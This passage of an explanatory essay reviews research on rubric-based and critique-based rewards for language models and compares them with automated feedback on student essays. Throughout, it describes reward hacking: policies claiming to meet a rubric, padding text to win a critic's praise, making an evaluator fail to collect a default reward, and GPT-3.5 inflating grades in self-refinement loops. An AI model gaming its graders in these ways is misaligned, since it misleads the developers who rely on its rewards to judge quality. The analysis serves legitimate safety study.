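| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Judges did somewhat better with rubrics they wrote themselves and far better with rubrics written by people, even though those people hadn't seen the answers. The test used deliberately hard pairs of answers, so the low scores exaggerate how often judges err on typical pairs. The test is also static, so it can't show whether human rubrics would stay reliable when used as rewards in training.

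In one example, a user asks what 120,000 will grow to in 30 years but doesn't give an interest rate. The human rubric rewards asking for the rate, but the model's rubric rewards a correct calculation, so under it an answer that assumes 3% scores higher than one that asks.

Judges sometimes ignored even a good rubric. One judge noted that an answer lacked the complete code the rubric required, but chose it anyway for its better explanation. The reward formula prevents this mistake because it adds up the verdicts without asking the judge for an overall preference.

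### Old failures and new ones

People who grade essays would recognize many of these problems. Short lists of criteria leave things out, and essay rubrics tend to neglect reasoning much as the medical rubrics neglected accuracy. A judge that accepts any mention of the topic makes the same kind of error as latent semantic analysis, which checks only for the right words. The judge that let a good explanation outweigh missing code showed something like the halo effect.

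These failures can happen even when no one is gaming the grader. A developer can look for them before training by adding up the weight the rubric gives to accuracy and having a careful reader recheck a sample of the judge's verdicts.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty graders and concludes that the damage depends less on the number of errors than on whether the policy can cause them. In one cited study, flipping the rewards for 40% of the questions lowered final math accuracy only from about 76% to 72%. In another, the grader wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct grader.

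While a random scoring error can change a student's grade, in training such errors largely cancel out over thousands of answers. But an error that the policy can trigger raises its reward every time. A rubric doesn't necessarily remove these errors. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, policies also hacked a scalar grader that had a rubric.

A model trained on rubric scores can trigger grading errors in its favor by claiming to meet the rubric without doing so, or by writing an outline instead of an answer. A student could also write "this essay has a clear thesis and strong evidence", but would get too few grades to learn whether the sentence helps.

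## Critiques used to revise a text instead of scoring it

A teacher who writes "this example doesn't support your thesis" gives the student something to fix, whatever grade comes with it. Language models can also use such comments to revise a text and then learn from the revision.

People make two separate claims for this approach. One is that critiques are more informative than scores. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a response that is redundant but correct and another that is compact but full of typos. Both might score 0.8, although their writers need different advice.

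The other claim, that critiques are harder to exploit, doesn't follow from the first. A critic who writes "the long introduction makes this essay thorough" gives detailed information but also teaches the writer to pad.

### Where the number comes back

For a language model, one cycle of learning from comments usually goes like this:

1. The model writes a draft.
2. A critic, which may be a person, another model or the same model, comments on it.
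3. The model writes one or more revisions, with the draft and the comments in its prompt.
4. A grader decides which revisions are worth learning from.
5. The training algorithm makes the model more likely to write those revisions straight away, without any comments.

Step 4 usually still involves a score, because someone has to check that the revision is better than the draft. Step 5 can also use a score to weight each revision, and step 2 depends on scores if the critic was trained on them. The policy can exploit these scores just as it could if there were no critiques.

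*Writer-R1* (2026) describes a system for open-ended writing in which one evaluator produces both comments and scores. The comments go to a separate revision procedure, and only the scores determine the reward. If the evaluator fails to return a valid score, the reward is 0.4. A policy that usually earned less would therefore increase its reward by writing text that made the evaluator fail.

Students who use Criterion, ETS's practice service, get a score too. According to ETS's *How the Criterion Service Works*, the score comes with comments on grammar, usage, mechanics, style, and organization and development. In *A Student Guide to Using Criterion*, ETS advises students to compare their score with the top score on the rubric and reminds them that Criterion doesn't score their content.

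### What students learn from automated comments

*The Impact of Short-Term Use of Criterion on Writing Skills* (Rock, 2007) reports a randomized trial by ETS with 1,464 ninth graders in 61 classes. Most of the teachers contributed two similar classes. For four weeks, some classes revised their essays using Criterion and the others using their teacher's usual feedback. All the students then wrote new essays by hand, without Criterion, and teachers from outside the study graded them.

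The Criterion classes scored 0.11 points higher for grammar, usage and mechanics on a four-point scale, an effect of 0.15 standard deviations. Their overall grades were 0.10 points higher on a six-point scale, a difference that was not statistically significant. In a 2010 experiment by Ronald Kellogg and colleagues with 59 students, those who received continuous feedback from Criterion also made fewer errors in grammar and mechanics, but their overall scores didn't significantly improve.

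Rock's evidence that Criterion improves only grammar is weak. The gain in overall grades was about 0.10 standard deviations, not much smaller than the gain in grammar. The grammar result was significant only by a one-tailed test, and the usual two-tailed test would give a p-value of about .09. Criterion may have small effects on both grammar and overall grades, or no effect at all.

*Automated feedback and writing* (2023), a meta-analysis of 20 studies with 2,828 students, found a larger average gain from automated feedback, 0.55 standard deviations. The table shows the gains by outcome and comparison group.

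| Outcome or comparison group | Average gain | Significantly above zero |
|---|---|---|
| Revision of the same text | 0.27 | No |
| A new text | 0.65 | Yes |
| Language, such as grammar | 0.61 | Yes |
| Content | 0.57 | Yes |
| Compared with no feedback | 0.59 | Yes |
| Compared with other feedback | 0.40 | No |

These averages suggest that students improved their content about as much as their language, and that the gains carried over to new texts. But none of the differences between the rows was statistically significant, and the results varied so much that the true effect in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from −1.02 to 2.12. MI Write's *Research Review*, by the vendor of another feedback tool, reports the opposite pattern for that tool, with modest improvements appearing more often in revisions than in first drafts of other essays.

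The meta-analysis also included only studies from scholarly journals, which may be more likely to publish positive results, although a statistical test found no sign of this. Rock's trial had more than half as many students as all 20 studies combined, so its much smaller effect deserves a lot of weight.

Comments from newer AI tools may be about as useful as comments from people. *How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback* (2025) combined 41 studies of 4,813 students and found a difference of 0.25 standard deviations in favor of AI feedback. The interval, from −0.11 to 0.60, is too wide to establish that the two are equally good.

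These studies test whether feedback tools help students, not whether comments are more informative than scores. Rock's Criterion classes received both comments and scores, and the instant feedback may have let them practice more. To isolate the effect of the comments, researchers would have to give one group both and another group only the score. Rock's trial also can't show whether students learned to game e-rater, because people graded the final essays.

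### Learning from revised solutions

In 2023, Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues used human comments to train a language model to summarize Reddit posts. The model wrote several revisions of each summary, and the researchers trained it to imitate the one that best incorporated the comment, so even this early method needed a way to rank the revisions.

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) arranges such training methods by how much of the critique they keep. Some train on the full text, while others reduce it to a single number.

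*Critique-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses critiques and numbers together. The model tries each math problem several times. If every attempt fails, it revises the attempts based on critiques, and a grader marks each revision right or wrong. The model then trains on the original attempts and a few of the revisions, with the marks as rewards. The marks determine what the model learns from the correct solutions that the critiques help it find.

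The researchers also argue mathematically that critiques should help. Suppose a solution has 10 steps with 5 options each. If a grader only marks whole solutions right or wrong, the model might have to try $5^{10}$, or nearly 10 million, combinations. If a critic always points out the first wrong step, the model can fix one step at a time and needs at most about $5 \times 10 = 50$ tries. This assumes the critic is always right.

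Real critics make mistakes but can still help. After ordinary reinforcement learning, a model with 7 billion parameters failed 29% of its training problems on all four tries. When told only that its solution was wrong, it solved 7% of those problems. Adding the correct final answer didn't help. With step-by-step critiques, it solved 55% of them, although only 60% of the critiques were valid.

The next table shows average accuracy on eight benchmarks after training with different kinds of feedback.

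| Feedback during training | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 32.0% | 53.2% |
| Scores only, better of two methods | 42.7% | 64.5% |
| Scores and "this solution is incorrect" | 44.6% | 66.0% |
| Scores and the correct answer | 45.3% | 66.3% |
| Scores and step-by-step critiques | 47.1% | 68.3% |

Saying that a solution is incorrect gives no more information than a score of zero, yet adding that statement raised accuracy by nearly 2 points, so the gain must come from the extra attempts and other changes to the training. The step-by-step critiques added a further 2.5 and 2.2 points, which is a better estimate of how much their content helped. This estimate is still rough, because the critic's verdict, rather than an answer key, also determined the reward in those runs.

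The researchers added the parts of their method to the smaller model's training one at a time. Including a random revision raised accuracy by 0.6 points, and choosing better revisions raised it by 0.7. Giving extra weight to words in the revisions that the model had been unlikely to write raised it the most, by 3.1 points. Most of the gain therefore depended on how the algorithm used the revisions, which the critiques had made possible.

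Qwen3 8B reached 68.1% when it critiqued its own solutions, so the critiques didn't have to come from a stronger model. Since the benchmarks have known answers, these results are good evidence that critiques are informative. The results don't show whether a policy would learn to write wrong solutions that the critic accepts.

### Turning comments into rewards for particular words

*Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses critiques to decide which parts of a text to reward or penalize. Its reward model writes a critique and then lists the good and bad passages. Each token in a good passage gets +1, each token in a bad one gets −1, and the rest get 0. In one example, a program fails because it never checks two ways of joining a pair of strings. An ordinary reward model gives the whole program −2, while this one explains the missing checks and penalizes the lines at fault.

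This method therefore turns the critique into many small numbers instead of one. The table compares the method with ordinary reinforcement learning from a single score and with Scheurer's method.

| Training method | Programs that passed tests | Summaries: overlap with human ones (ROUGE-L) | General requests: AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | 62.5% | .262 | 32.4 |
| Scheurer's method | 62.3% | .259 | 30.1 |
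| Rewards for passages, without reasoning first | 59.2% | .275 | 28.6 |
| Rewards for passages, with reasoning first | 66.1% | .291 | 34.7 |

The full method did best on all three tasks. GPT-4o labeled the examples used to train the reward model, and the results were worse when it marked passages without first reasoning about the text. That version did worse than a single score on two of the three tasks, so more detailed rewards evidently help only if they are assigned to the right passages.

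These experiments test informativeness. The programming result is the most convincing, because running a program shows whether it works. The reward has an obvious weak point in its resistance. Each token in a passage that the reward model marks as good earns the same credit, so a policy could increase its reward by lengthening those passages.

### Learning from comments without a score

Luo and colleagues remove the explicit score. They collect responses to many requests, along with comments on each response, and train a model to reproduce each response from the request and comment. After training, a user can get a good response by putting praise in the prompt, such as "the code is correct, efficient and compact". The model then writes the kind of response that would have received that comment.

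In further rounds, the model writes responses with praise in its prompt, a critic writes new comments on them, and the model trains on the results. In pilot experiments, this method matched or beat strong score-based methods, which supports the claim about how informative comments are.

Luo and colleagues also write that their method avoids the risk of reward hacking. But their own mathematics gives a reason for doubt. If training works perfectly, the probability of response $o$ to request $x$, given praise $c^+$, is

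$$\pi(o \mid x, c^+) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid x)\; p(c^+ \mid x, o)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model and $p(c^+ \mid x, o)$ is the probability that the critic would praise the response. They show that this is also the best policy for a reward of $\log p(c^+ \mid x, o)$, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. The critic's chance of giving praise therefore acts as a hidden reward.

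Suppose a model pads 20% of its responses, and the critic praises 60% of padded responses but only 30% of unpadded ones. After the first stage of training, the model pads 33% of its responses when asked for a praiseworthy one. Each further round doubles the odds of padding, so after four more rounds it pads 89% of them. The model has learned to exploit the critic's bias toward padding even though no one assigned a score.

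### Essays that improve only in the critic's view

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, tested resistance directly, using essays. They started with 23 human-written college application essays. One copy of a language model graded each essay on a rubric and wrote comments, and another copy revised it. The two copies repeated this five times, and no training took place. Three human annotators then graded each essay without seeing the earlier drafts or comments.

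When GPT-3.5 filled both roles, its grades rose well above the human grades, which fell in the last round. Both sets of grades kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. For depth, detail and style, the human grades leveled off after one revision or later declined. The comments therefore improved the grammar, but most of the other gains appeared only in the model's grades.

Unlike the judge, another copy of GPT-3.5 graded each essay without seeing the conversation, and its grades were close to the human ones. The gap between the judge's grades and the annotators' was also not statistically significant when the writer and the judge could see different numbers of earlier drafts. Pan and colleagues suggest that sharing the same history leads the writer and the judge to misread the rubric in the same way. A developer who uses such a loop should therefore have the final text checked by a grader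 that hasn't seen the conversation.

GPT-4 showed less reward hacking, and human grades of its later revisions rose. Both models are now old, so current ones may do better. The experiment shows that written comments don't prevent reward hacking, but not whether they reduce it, because the writer always received scores along with the comments.

### One model that scores essays and gives advice

Training a model to score essays can ruin its feedback. *Beyond Score Prediction* (Alibaba Cloud, July 2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to write feedback on an essay and then score it. One version earned rewards only for accurate scores, while the other also earned them for good feedback, based on a checklist of 166 items (about 21 for each of the eight ASAP essay questions).

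| Version | Agreement with human scores (QWK) | Checklist score for feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Not reported | .618 |
| Rewarded for scores only | .802 | .446 |
| Rewarded for scores and feedback | .803 | .679 |

The two trained versions scored essays equally well, but the one rewarded only for scores wrote much worse feedback. It called one essay "nuanced and emotionally resonant" and gave the student no usable advice, although the essay was full of errors such as "emence" for "immense".

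On one of the essay questions, this version's feedback briefly improved and then got much worse, while its scores became more accurate. The researchers suggest that the model first used the feedback to work out the score, then learned to score essays directly. The feedback could then deteriorate during training without hurting the scores, which fits the earlier evidence that a grader's score need not depend on its critique.

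The researchers had GPT-6 Astra apply the checklist to feedback on 240 essays. They also had two engineers compare pairs of feedback for specificity, helpfulness and validity, with one engineer judging each pair. The engineers preferred the version with feedback rewards to the scores-only version 96% of the time and to the untrained model 65% of the time. On a separate set of 136 pairs, the two engineers agreed on 85% before discussing them. Teachers might have had different preferences, and no students used the feedback to revise their essays.

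This study offers some evidence that rewarding a policy for its feedback can improve that feedback, because the judges of the final feedback differed from the model that supplied the rewards. But the feedback reward was active in only 290 of 6,075 training steps, so the policy had little opportunity to exploit it. The study doesn't test whether critiques are more informative or harder to exploit than scores, since the feedback itself was being graded.

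The improvement was also uneven. On the same essay question, the share of feedback with usable suggestions for revision rose from 2% to 100%. The share that quoted the essay accurately rose only from 37% to 42%, and the share that corrected language errors accurately from 42% to 48%. A student who followed the advice could therefore add new mistakes to the essay.
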